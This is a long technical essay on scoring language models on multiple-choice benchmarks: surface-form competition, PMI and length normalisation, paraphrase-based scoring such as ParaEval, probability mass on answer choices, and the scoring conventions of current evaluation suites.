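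Nobody has fully explained why averaging works when it does. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it may be a crude version of the same division. Common methods of building a vocabulary produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so an option with more tokens is usually a rarer string, and its length can serve as a rough measure of its prior. Averaging by character treats "yes" and "no" differently because "yes" has one more letter, which is why *OLMES* applies no correction to BoolQ. Raw sums avoid that problem but favour the shorter of two texts. The experiments in *Under the Influence* (2026) use them despite this bias.

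### Scoring the same string every time

Holtzman and colleagues also used COPA to investigate what caused the gains. One of its questions begins "The bar closed because" and offers the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first ending more probability, although bars normally close at a fixed hour, not because they are full. The researchers then reversed the question and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both measurements are of the same string, so neither option can lose probability to other wordings of itself. GPT-3 gave the string more probability after "It was 3 AM so".

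The ending's score in the original question depended heavily on its wording. Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30AM" lowered its log-probability from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed question, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

They reversed the whole dataset in this way and ran all eight models on it. Raw, averaged and PMI scoring gave identical accuracies on the reversed questions, but this agreement was bound to occur. If the scored string never changes, its length and its prior never change either, and dividing by them cannot alter the order of the options. (WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, has this structure from the start, so *OLMES* treats the choice of rule there as irrelevant.)

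If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw scoring, raw scoring should do better on the reversed questions, which remove the competition, than on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues write that it does, but their figures are mixed. Reversal raised accuracy for four models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Averaged over the eight models, reversal raised the accuracy of raw scoring by 0.7 points, while switching to PMI scoring on the original questions raised accuracy by 2.9.

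They nevertheless concluded that competition was the primary reason why raw and averaged scoring trailed PMI. Their argument rests on a symmetry. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

and P(x) is the same for every option, so PMI scoring should pick the option that makes the question most probable, which is what the reversed test measures directly. In practice the two differ, with 89.2% for PMI on the original questions against 83.6% on the reversed ones for the largest model. The researchers blame awkward phrasing, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites and reversal can leave a pronoun ahead of the noun it refers to. That is plausible. But if awkward phrasing costs several points, the reversed score cannot reveal how many points competition had cost.

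A second problem would remain even with better phrasing. Using a constant string removes competition, but it also removes every other difference between the options as strings, including length, rarity and how often people give that answer regardless of the question. Even a large and consistent rise on the reversed questions would not have shown which of these changes caused it.

### What dividing by a prior corrects

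The identity from the previous section, which splits a string's probability into a class probability and a wording share, shows what PMI scoring does to each part. Let s be a listed option and c its meaning class. Applying the identity above and below the line gives

P(s | x) / P(s | d) = [P(c | x) / P(c | d)] × [P(s | c, x) / P(s | c, d)]

The second bracket compares the wording share with and without the question. If the question does not affect how the model would phrase the answer, the two shares are equal and cancel. PMI scoring is useful because it can remove the penalty for a rare wording in this way without a list of the other wordings. In the bath example, "Whirlpool bath" had a share of 0.05 and a class probability of 0.60. If its share is also 0.05 without the question, its class has a prior of 0.002, the same as "Puddle". The PMI scores of 300 and 50 then have the same six-to-one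 ratio as the class probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10.

That result depended on the equal priors. The first bracket still contains P(c | d), so PMI scoring measures how much the question *raises* the probability of a meaning, and that probability can rise a lot and still be low. Suppose a science question has the options "Water" and "Glycerol". The model gives the meaning water a probability of 0.5, with 0.4 on the string "Water". It gives the meaning glycerol a probability of 0.05, all on the string "Glycerol". Water is the answer to many science questions, so "Water" has a prior of 0.2, while "Glycerol" has a prior of 0.01.

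| Option | Class probability | String probability | Prior of the string | PMI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| "Glycerol" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

PMI scoring selects "Glycerol", although the model assigns water ten times the probability. Raw scoring would have given the correct answer despite the competition. Raising the probability of "Water" helps little, because a string with a prior of 0.2 can never have a ratio above 5. If the model gave "Water" 0.95 and "Glycerol" 0.05, the ratios would be 4.75 and 5, and "Glycerol" would still have the higher score.

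Wiegreffe and colleagues made the general objection in 2023 that there is no reason in principle why PMI scoring should select the option whose whole class is most probable. They also point out that it introduces a new competition among questions. The probabilities P(x | y) sum to one over all the questions x that an answer y might belong to, so when an answer fits many questions, each gets only a small share, and popular answers receive artificially low scores.

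Defenders of PMI scoring can argue that a quiz is not a random sample of questions. If its author has made every listed option equally likely to be right, the model's prior should not affect the choice, and the best option is the one with the highest P(x | y), which PMI scoring picks. I think this is a good argument for the rule, but it would hold just as well in a language where each answer had exactly one wording. PMI scoring could therefore raise accuracy there without any surface-form competition to correct.

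Zhao and colleagues had already described a bias of that sort. GPT-3 tends to favour answers that are common in its training data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia", which are different countries, not two wordings of one answer. On DBPedia, a balanced test with 14 topic labels, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to predict labels more often when their names were more common on the web (r = 0.67). Dividing by a prior counteracts both this bias and the penalty for rare wordings. The below-chance 10.6% on OpenBookQA is consistent with either effect, since the right options could have had low prior probability because of unusual wording or unusual meaning.

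Surface-form competition would produce the 2021 gains, but so would a bias towards common answers, and accuracy under a new scoring rule does not distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires rewording an option without changing its meaning.

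## Experiments that reword the answer options

In option-string scoring, rewording an option does not change the model's distribution over answers. If a rewording that keeps the meaning changes the model's choice, the wording must be responsible. In *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering*, Niu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. They applied it to the right options of questions that a model had answered correctly. Under length-averaged scoring, GPT-2's accuracy on COPA, the test of causes and effects, fell from 73.6% to 4.6%. The successful attacks replaced about 17% of the words in an option.

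That 4.6% is a worst case, because the program searched for damaging wordings and changed only the right option, so it is more informative to compare scoring rules under the same attack. Accuracy fell to 16.2% with a length-averaged form of PMI scoring, but only from 79.4% to 59.0% with SEQA, the method that Niu and colleagues proposed. SEQA is meant to estimate each option's class probability from samples. GPT-2 generates 500 answers to the question, a second model rates how similar each answer is to each option, and SEQA picks the option with the most support from similar answers. An option's exact wording affects the result only through the similarity ratings, which is why synonyms reduce accuracy less.

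### Two models trained on the same text

In June 2026 Janeiro and colleagues at Meta tested whether ordinary benchmark wording misleads people who compare models, which an attack of this kind does not show. They trained models that should know the same facts but favour different words. They used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS to translate DCLM-EDU, a corpus of English web text, into Spanish, then trained a model on each version at each of three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). Each language had its own vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with about five characters per token in both. A vocabulary built mainly for English would have split Spanish words into more tokens and so lowered their scores.

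These controls removed much of the gap between the languages. On ARC-Easy, with length-corrected scores, the 1-billion-parameter Spanish model trailed the English one by 14.3 points when it was trained on a separate Spanish web corpus and used the vocabulary of Meta's Llama models. The gap fell to 11.8 points with a Spanish vocabulary, and to 5.9 when the model was also trained on the translated corpus.

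The remaining gap between the Spanish and English models depended on how the researchers scored the answers. It was 5.3 points under raw scoring, 8.0 under a per-token average and 4.4 under PMI scoring, but it disappeared when the models wrote out their own answers. The gap is therefore probably an artefact of scoring fixed strings.

The wording of the options was only part of the cause, however. In the first tests, the Spanish questions sat in a template with the English words "Question" and "Answer", and the prompt had no solved examples. These are the raw scores for one pair of models as the researchers corrected the set-up (they computed the gaps before rounding):

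| Set-up on ARC-Easy, 1 billion parameters | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English template, no solved examples | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Template in the language of the test | 71.6 | 67.6 | 4.0 |
| Five solved examples added | 72.3 | 70.6 | 1.8 |
| Options reworded as well | 70.4 | 70.7 | −0.3 |

A better prompt removed 3.5 points of the 5.3-point gap, and rewording the options then removed about two more. Rewording was less successful under length-corrected scoring, where a gap of 2.5 points remained.

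### Keeping the best of six wordings

The last row of the table uses ParaEval, the scoring method that Janeiro and colleagues propose. First, a language model (Claude in the main experiments) writes five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. A program then deletes duplicates and any paraphrase that also appears under a different option, but always keeps the original wording. The tested model scores each remaining string, and each option receives the score of its most probable wording:

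score(option) = max log P(s | x), over its wordings s

The option with the highest score is the model's choice. Using up to six wordings per option roughly triples the amount of text to process. On eight GPUs, the average test time for the 8-billion-parameter models rose from 23 to 55 seconds.

Rewording the right option changed the model's choice on one ARC-Easy question about ecological relationships. The original wording, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2 and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6. The paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5, which made it about 40 times as probable as the original, and won. Rewording can also show that a right answer won only because of how a wrong option was worded. In a genetics question, the wrong option "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" scored −30.3. The shorter paraphrase "Genes can skip generations" scored −12.7 and overtook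 the right answer, whose best wording scored −17.4.

The next table gives averages over three training runs at 1 billion parameters. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from many subjects.

| Test | English and Spanish, original wording | Gap | English and Spanish, ParaEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 and 70.0 | 2.30 | 70.5 and 70.2 | 0.28 |
| MMLU | 33.5 and 30.9 | 2.68 | 34.4 and 33.9 | 0.49 |
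| HellaSwag | 44.4 and 43.6 | 0.82 | 41.3 and 41.5 | −0.16 |

The initial MMLU gap was larger at 3 and 8 billion parameters (3.8 and 3.4 points), and ParaEval reduced it to about half a point at both sizes.

HellaSwag scores fell in both languages, even though every option could now be scored on its best wording. Chizhov and colleagues found errors in most of the test's wrong endings, which may explain the drop. Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% on questions whose wrong endings had grammatical errors or typos, against 62% on the whole test, so these errors make the questions slightly easier. A paraphraser that writes clean prose removes this clue to the right answer.

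The size of the fall depends on the paraphraser. One English model fell from 44.5% to 41.5% with Claude's paraphrases, 42.8% with GPT's and 44.1% with Gemini's. The HellaSwag gap between the languages depends just as much on the paraphraser. Gemini's paraphrases left the gap at 0.8 points for the smallest models and moved it only from 1.6 to 1.5 for the largest, and GPT's changed it little more. Janeiro and colleagues write that the choice of paraphraser does not affect the trend. This is true of their ARC and MMLU results but hardly of HellaSwag.

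Comparing English with Spanish also means comparing two versions of each test. To avoid this, the researchers translated the Spanish corpus back into English, trained another 1-billion-parameter model on it and gave both English models the original English tests. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on back-translated text scored 70.0% and the ordinary model scored 72.3%. With ParaEval, they scored 70.3% and 70.4%. On HellaSwag, the model trained on back-translated text trailed by 4.4 points without ParaEval and led by 1.2 points with it.

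A question about preventing disease shows the difference in vocabulary. The ordinary model gave "getting a vaccination" a log-probability of −7.6, while the back-translated model gave it −16.2. For the single word "vaccination", the back-translated model gave the higher value, −1.6 compared with the ordinary model's −4.5. Both models chose a wrong option in the original test and the right one under ParaEval.

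### Rewording only the right or only the wrong options

ParaEval rewords every option because an option with six chances to score well has an advantage over an option with one. The researchers measured this advantage by rewording only the right answers. On ARC-Easy, the English 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 72.3% to 79.9% with Claude's paraphrases, and the other two paraphrasers gave similar results (81.0% and 79.7%). When the researchers reworded the wrong options too, the score dropped to 70.4%.

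Under ParaEval, 102 English answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In those 149 questions, a wrong option scored higher than the best wording of the right answer, so it would also have scored higher than the original wording. Rewording only the wrong options would therefore change at least 149 answers, or about six points, from right to wrong.

The effect of selection is clearer on MMLU. Rewording only the right answers raised the same model's accuracy from 33.3% to 62.5% with Claude's paraphrases and to 70.5% with Gemini's, whereas rewording every option with Claude gave 34.0%. Suppose a model knows nothing, and the score of every wording is a random draw from one distribution. The right option has six draws and the three wrong options have one each, so the highest of the nine belongs to the right option with probability 6/9, or 67%. Real wordings of an option are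 not independent draws, but the calculation shows that an accuracy in the sixties need not reflect any hidden knowledge of the subject.

Selection has a similar effect when testers reword the question. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the chat model Llama-2-70B averaged 29.2 with one wording per request. Counting only the best of eleven wordings for each request raised the average to 54.9, and counting only the worst lowered it to 9.4.

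Janeiro and colleagues describe right-answer rewording as an upper bound and advise against using it as a score. For models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, they report an effect of 5 to 9 points in the text, but their tables show increases of 3.4 to 21.6 points, with the largest on MMLU.

Rewording all the options can still leave them with unequal chances, because some answers have fewer distinct paraphrases than others. If the right option kept six wordings and each wrong one kept four, the ignorant model in the calculation would score 6/18, or 33%, instead of 25%.

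Faulty paraphrases are a more serious concern. Some of the researchers checked 20 paraphrases in each language and accepted all 20 in Spanish and 19 in English. The rejected one answered a question about "two terms" for describing weather with a longer description of wind and erosion. *Apples to Apples?* makes the same point, that paraphrases can carry different information. A question with four options has up to 20 paraphrases, so an error rate of one in 20 would mean about one faulty paraphrase per question on average. The maximum is sensitive to such errors because a single string that is too easy to predict can decide the question. In a Spanish question about cells, the paraphrases shortened the right answer, "are made of cells", to "cells" and a wrong one, "are made of organs", to "organs". The model gave "organs" a slightly higher probability, so its answer was marked wrong.

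### The maximum and the sum

ParaEval scores each answer by its most probable wording, without adding up the probabilities of all its wordings. The top wording's probability is the answer's total probability times that wording's share of it, so the score still depends on how the model divides probability among wordings. Suppose a model spreads 0.6 evenly over six wordings of the right answer and puts 0.2 on the only wording of a wrong one. Each right wording has 0.1, so taking the maximum picks the wrong answer, while summing picks the right one, 0.6 to 0.2. ParaEval can help when an answer's original wording is unfamiliar to the model, but it does not measure the total probability that surface-form competition has divided.

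The two rules usually agree because the sum of six probabilities is between one and six times the largest. They can choose differently only if the probabilities of two options' most probable wordings are within a factor of six of each other, or about 1.8 in log-probability. In the appendix to their study, Janeiro and colleagues compare both rules with a third, the average log-probability of an option's wordings. They use ARC-Easy for the smallest models and ARC-Challenge for the others.

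| Model size | Maximum: English score, gap | Sum: English score, gap | Average: English score, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.5, 0.28 | 71.2, 0.58 | 67.2, 4.84 |
| 3 billion | 48.3, 0.51 | 48.9, 1.37 | 45.4, 5.97 |
| 8 billion | 56.7, 0.50 | 57.3, 1.11 | 52.3, 4.10 |

The maximum and the sum give accuracies less than one point apart. On these tests, replacing a poor wording with a good one improves accuracy much more than adding the probabilities of the other wordings. This may be partly because the sum includes too few wordings, since six paraphrases can miss much of a class. The sum can also count some probability twice when one wording begins with another, because the scores leave out the end symbol.

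The average does badly because it averages log-probabilities, so one clumsy paraphrase with a log-probability of −30 can give an otherwise likely answer a low score. Averaging the probabilities themselves would avoid this, and would make the same choices as the sum if every option had the same number of wordings.

Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because it leaves the smallest gaps overall. That is a good reason only if the true gap is zero, which is the assumption behind the experiment. The better reason is that the maximum shows whether the model favours the right answer when each option has its most natural wording. Measuring the model's confidence in an answer requires the sum.

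Testers who reword prompts must also choose between a maximum and an average. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the maximum to developers who will build one prompt template into a product, and advises them to check the chosen template on new examples. It recommends the average for measuring robustness. ParaEval's maximum has no such practical use because it selects a new wording for every option in every question.

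*Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge more strictly, as the fraction of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a score ranks the right answer higher. Suppose a model gives two wordings of the right answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and gives a wrong answer 0.1. The maximum gives the model full credit, but the pairwise measure gives it half, because only one of the two right wordings ranks above the wrong answer. The paper also found that scores computed from three models' internal states revealed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores based on token probabilities. The maximum and the sum may therefore both understate what a model knows.

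### Whether the models had the same knowledge

The case for ParaEval depends on the matched models having learned the same information, which requires an accurate translation. Three language models rated a sample of 500 translated documents, giving average scores of 4.51 out of 5 for meaning and 4.44 for completeness. The strictest of the three gave an average of 4.18 for meaning. The researchers filtered out only clear failures, such as a long document cut to less than a fifth of its length, so the Spanish corpus must have lost some information. Translating it back into English may have lost more.

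Even with a perfect translation, a model might not learn the same things as it would from the original text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained small models on English text machine-translated from other languages, and none matched the perplexity of a model trained on original English. The source language also affected the grammar they learned. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compared repeating a text in training with paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing was slightly harmful at 1 billion parameters, but at 7 billion and above it helped to prevent the overfitting that set in after about 20 repetitions. Both experiments are reasons to check the assumption of "identical knowledge", but neither shows that the Spanish or back-translated models learned fewer facts, since perplexity is itself sensitive to wording and Janeiro and colleagues used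 one translation per text.

If the assumption is false, ParaEval may be removing a real difference. One check is whether it also shrinks differences that are certainly real, such as the one between small and large models. On HellaSwag, the English 8-billion-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter one by 10.2 points with the original wording and by 10.3 with ParaEval. On MMLU, the lead was 7.7 points both times. ParaEval therefore does not simply shrink every difference between models, which is good evidence that most of the gap it removed came from wording, although a real difference of about half a point would be hard to detect.

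Developers choosing training data need to know whether such gaps are real. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus, using two scoring set-ups. Under option-string scoring, the model trained on MADLAD-400, a corpus of native Norwegian web text, ranked highest, and the models trained on two machine-translated corpora ranked lowest. Under letter scoring, the models trained on the translated corpora ranked highest and the MADLAD-400 model ranked last. The set-ups also differed in four other respects, including the metric, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the wording of the options alone. Even so, a developer's conclusion about whether translated text was good training material could have depended on which set-up they used.

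### Larger models

Janeiro and colleagues also applied ParaEval to four open-weight models from other developers: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Nemotron-3 120B and GPT-OSS 120B. The gap between English and Spanish narrowed in all 15 comparisons they report, from an average of 5.6 points to 4.3. The largest reduction was for Qwen on MMLU, from 7.3 to 4.1. Using more paraphrases narrowed the gap further. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's gap fell from 4.4 points to 3.1 with only Claude's paraphrases, and to 1.9 with a larger pool from all three paraphrasers.

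Wording therefore affects the scores of large models too, but about three-quarters of the average gap remained. These models' English and Spanish training data was not matched, so part of the remaining gap may come from a real difference in knowledge. Unlike the smaller experiments, this one cannot separate such a difference from the effect of wordings the paraphrasers missed.

When the options appear in the prompt, their wording can also affect a model's answers for reasons that may not involve split probability. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. Changing that option from "Something else" to "None of the above" raised accuracy from 16.7% to 32.3%. With eleven options, the same change had almost no effect.

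### Longer lists of accepted answers

Fixed wordings also cause errors when a model writes its own answer and a program marks it correct only if it matches a reference. The program rejects correct answers that are worded differently, although no option loses probability to another. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) give the example of a system that names Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" and gets no credit because the reference is "Timothy Donald Cook". They added aliases from online databases, which raised the average number of accepted answers per question from one to 14 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. An existing system's score rose from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA and by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

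Adding reference answers can only raise a score, much like rewording only the right option in a multiple-choice test. Si and colleagues note that a list of every possible string would give any system a perfect score. They therefore checked 50 answers per dataset that were newly marked correct because they matched an alias, and judged 48 valid on Natural Questions and all 50 on TriviaQA. Aliases were less reliable as training data for SQuAD, a test based on Wikipedia passages, where 16 of 50 sampled examples were wrong. One example listed "France" as an answer to a question about which French city a torch relay had started in.

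Janeiro and colleagues extended the reference lists with paraphrases, adding local names and versions with or without an article. At 1 billion parameters, the gap between their English and Spanish models on Natural Questions fell from 2.22 points to 0.03. They translated the prompts and added five solved examples at the same time, so the longer lists may not account for the whole drop. On TriviaQA the gap shrank less, from 6.12 to 4.36 points for the smallest models and from 6.12 to 2.20 for the largest. They suspected that their lists still lacked many valid Spanish answers. When they used three language models to judge the answers instead, every TriviaQA gap fell below two points.

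## Measurements of how much probability reaches the listed options

Six paraphrases cover only some of the ways to word an answer, so rewording experiments cannot measure the total probability an option has lost to other wordings. However, a tester can add up the probabilities of the answer strings on the test and subtract the sum from one to find the most that unlisted wordings could have received. In 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues developed a measurement based on this limit and applied it to six models released between 2020 and 2022. Those models are now several generations old, but the method works for any model whose probabilities a tester can read.

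### A ceiling on competition

Let s be a listed option, c(s) its meaning class and x the prompt. In symbols, the measure of competition used in the earlier bath example is

competition = Σ [P(c(s) | x) − P(s | x)]

Unlike this sum, the probability mass on answer choices (PMA) requires only the listed strings:

PMA = Σ P(s | x)

If the options have different meanings, their classes do not overlap, and the class probabilities sum to at most one. Subtracting PMA from both sides of that inequality gives

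0 ≤ competition ≤ 1 − PMA

In that example, "Whirlpool bath" had a probability of 0.03 and "Puddle" had 0.10. The PMA of these two options is 0.13, so competition is at most 0.87. Actual competition was 0.57, because the other 0.30 went to strings outside both classes. A tester who knew only the two string probabilities could not have separated the 0.57 from the 0.30.

Because the scores leave out the end symbol, PMA can exceed one when one option begins with another, as "200" begins with "2". Wiegreffe and colleagues found this overlap in at most 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, five of 500 from CommonsenseQA and none of 500 from OpenBookQA.

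The ceiling also gives a test for single questions. Suppose a model gives "Whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything unlisted. In the worst case for "Whirlpool bath", all of that 0.10 belongs to other names for a puddle. The class probability of "Puddle" would then be 0.45, still below 0.55, so competition cannot have changed the choice. In general, if s₁ is the most probable option and s₂ the runner-up, the choice is safe when

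1 − PMA < P(s₁ | x) − P(s₂ | x)

A question that fails this test may still be unaffected. In the variant of the bath example where both options had a wording share of 0.05, PMA was 0.035, but the correct option still scored higher because both options lost probability in the same proportion. The test applies only to raw scoring, since dividing scores by length or by a prior can reverse a choice for other reasons.

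### Six models and three prompts

Three of the six models were base models: OpenAI's GPT-3 curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and davinci (about 175 billion), and Meta's OPT 30B. The other three had further training to follow instructions: OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, and Google's FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters). FLAN-T5's training data included OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so its MMLU results are more informative than its results on those two datasets.

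Wiegreffe and colleagues tested each question in three prompt formats. The first contained only the question. The second also listed the options ("snacks, naps, kites, or warmth"), but the model still had to produce the full text of its answer. The third labeled the options with letters, and the researchers scored only the letters. They ran each format with zero, one, two, four or eight solved examples. For three of the models, they repeated the tests that included examples with three different example sets.

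The table shows accuracy on MMLU with one solved example and, in parentheses, the average PMA. Both are percentages, and guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last column is the rank correlation between accuracy and PMA across all 15 combinations of prompt and number of examples.

| Model | Question only | Options listed | Options lettered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9 (2.5) | 30.8 (71.4) | 27.3 (97.9) | −0.84 |
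| GPT-3 curie | 34.2 (2.6) | 31.2 (57.9) | 26.4 (98.5) | −0.84 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 38.5 (4.4) | 38.1 (80.1) | 41.2 (98.7) | 0.45 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 (3.4) | 38.6 (85.2) | 40.1 (97.6) | 0.47 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 (3.4) | 52.9 (92.9) | 54.3 (99.4) | 1.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 (4.9) | 64.4 (95.0) | 65.3 (99.9) | 0.98 |

When the prompt contained only the question, less than 5% of the probability reached the listed strings. Fewer than 4% of the questions passed the safety test, so competition could in principle have changed almost any answer. Listing the options in the prompt raised the share of safe questions to between 25% (curie) and 95% (text-davinci-003). With lettered options and two solved examples, at least 95% of questions were safe for all three instruction-tuned models on all three datasets.

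The high PMA for lettered options is unsurprising, because a letter has no synonyms. The list prompt gives better evidence that showing the options reduces competition, because with that prompt the model still has to put its probability on full answers.

### What the options contribute and what the question contributes

To separate the two effects, Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the models prompts with no solved examples that left out the question, the options or both. When both were missing, the prompt was only a question mark, and PMA on MMLU averaged 0%. Showing the options without the question raised it to 67.23%. Accuracy stayed near chance in both conditions (24.17% and 30.1%), as expected without the question. Adding the question then raised PMA by an average of only 2.97 points but accuracy by 11.88 points.

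This makes sense if the model uses the options to determine which strings are acceptable and the question to determine which of them is right. Given only the question about submerging oneself in water, a model may put most of its probability on the right meaning, but nothing in the question favors the wording "Whirlpool bath" over "Bathtub". PMA therefore mainly measures how well the prompt conveys the form of the answer, and it can be high even on a subject the model has learned nothing about.

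A model can decide more by the options than by understanding the question. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this tendency "choice sensitivity" and proposes a score that isolates how much the question shifts the probabilities.

If competition were the main obstacle to accuracy, accuracy should rise with PMA. It did for FLAN-T5, with a correlation of 1.00 on all three datasets, and for text-davinci-003, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00. For curie and OPT 30B, correlations were negative on every dataset, from −0.42 to −0.91. The two remaining models had correlations of about −0.6 on CommonsenseQA and about 0.8 on OpenBookQA.

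The drop in accuracy could be severe. On CommonsenseQA with one solved example, OPT 30B scored 57.4% when given only the question, with a PMA of 1.6%. With lettered options, its PMA was 97.3% but its accuracy was 18.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. The model had learned to reply with a letter but not which letter to choose. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that base models do better with the question alone because that prompt is closest to ordinary text prediction.

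These correlations do not show whether competition lowers accuracy, because the prompts also differ in other ways. A model that is shown the options can compare them and rule some out. FLAN-T5 had also been trained on similar prompts, so its accuracy could have risen with PMA even if competition had never caused a wrong answer. The results also do not show that instruction tuning alone explains the difference between the models, because Wiegreffe and colleagues had no pair of models that they knew to differ only in that respect.

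### When PMI scoring helped and when it hurt

Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored every set-up with PMI. They report that PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the options, in line with the original results from 2021. But their tables show gains in only 88 of 90 comparisons. The two exceptions, both for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA, were losses of 0.2 and 1.4 points. The largest gains were on OpenBookQA, where text-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 63.0% without solved examples.

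When the prompt listed the options, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. On MMLU without solved examples, FLAN-T5 fell from 51.8% to 39.1% and text-davinci-003 from 60.6% to 52.5%. The identity that splits a string's probability into class probability and wording share suggests why. When the options are in the prompt, the model copies their wording, so the listed string receives nearly all of its class's probability. But the researchers computed the prior after a short text without the options ("The correct answer is:"), where a rare wording still has a small share. Dividing by that prior corrects for a small share that the listed string no longer has, which raises the scores of rare wordings too much.

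This cannot be the full explanation, because accuracy was lower still when the researchers tried a prior that included the options, which should have removed the mismatch. On OpenBookQA, PMI did not lower text-davinci-003's accuracy even with the options listed. Accuracy was 77.0% under both rules without examples, and PMI raised it by 3.2 points with one example. The right answers on that test have a low prior probability, which favours PMI whatever the prompt contains.

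For a strong model, PMI also worked less well than showing the options. On MMLU, text-davinci-003 scored 50.7% with PMI and the question alone, about ten points lower than with listed options and raw scoring. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend PMI without options for base models and lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

### Unlisted probability that is not on synonyms

A low PMA means competition is possible but does not show that it occurred, because the unlisted probability may be on wrong answers, formatting or irrelevant text. For the bare question mark, for example, PMA was 0%, so the upper bound on competition was 100%, even though there was no question and so no answer to reword.

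*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a more recent model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The model gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. It had started to answer the quoted question, so "A" was not another way of writing one of the permitted numbers.

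The researchers measured "option mass", the total probability of the options' first tokens, which is at least as large as the probability of the full options. Its median was below one half for all nine models tested with this prompt. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median above one half for all nine. For Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, a missing space at the end of the prompt caused a large part of the low option mass, because much of the probability went to the space.

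Constrained scoring hides such failures because it rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one, however small they were. Guo and colleagues found that the rescaled forecasts of three Qwen3 models had an average AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. When they wrote the start of the reply for the models, option mass was high and the average AUROC rose to 0.615, but the forecasts still had a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

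A score can also be useful when the option mass is tiny. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether its proposed answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". On MMLU, the same three Qwen3 models mostly replied with a letter, and "True" and "False" together had a median mass of at most about one in eight billion. The probability of "True" alone had an AUROC of 0.503 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.660. On TriviaQA, the same change raised it from 0.473 to 0.860. The ratio between two very small probabilities evidently still carried information about correctness.

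A tester who finds a low PMA therefore needs to check what the model would write instead. If it would write "Bathtub", competition is a plausible explanation. If it would write a line break or answer another question, the prompt needs fixing, and adding synonyms to the list won't solve the problem.

### Option strings in current evaluations

Developers still score option strings because showing the options does not help a model that cannot yet use them. *OLMES*, the 2024 standard for testing base models, scores every model by option string and by letter and keeps the better result. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of its 15 models scored near chance by letter but above chance by option string. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 69.0% by option string and 93.7% by letter.

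The better scoring method can also change during training. OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored at chance on MMLU when answering by letter until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its option-string score was already informative by then, but later levelled off while its letter score kept rising.

Published scores do not always make the scoring method clear. *OLMES* cites two results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, both obtained with 25 solved examples in the prompt. A public leaderboard listed 60.2%, based on the text of each answer option, while Meta reported 78.6%, based on the option letters. Llama 3 8B led the older Llama 2 13B by less than one point on the leaderboard but by about 11 points when both were scored by letter.

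*OLMES* assigns each dataset one of three formulas for option strings. The same formulas appear in *Metrics*, part of the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, the open-source software that many developers use to run benchmarks.

| Formula | Datasets in *OLMES* | Name in lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | BoolQ, WinoGrande | `acc` |
| Log-probability per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa | `acc_norm` |
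| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | `acc_mutual_info` |

*Dual-objective Language Models*, which follows *OLMES* on PMI, also used the per-character formula for the same five datasets in December 2025. *Global PIQA* (2025) also scores option strings for base models. In 2026, Qian and colleagues did the same in experiments on Norwegian models, as did Janeiro and colleagues on ParaEval, where rewording still affected models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Option-string scoring is therefore still part of model development, especially for small models and unfinished ones.

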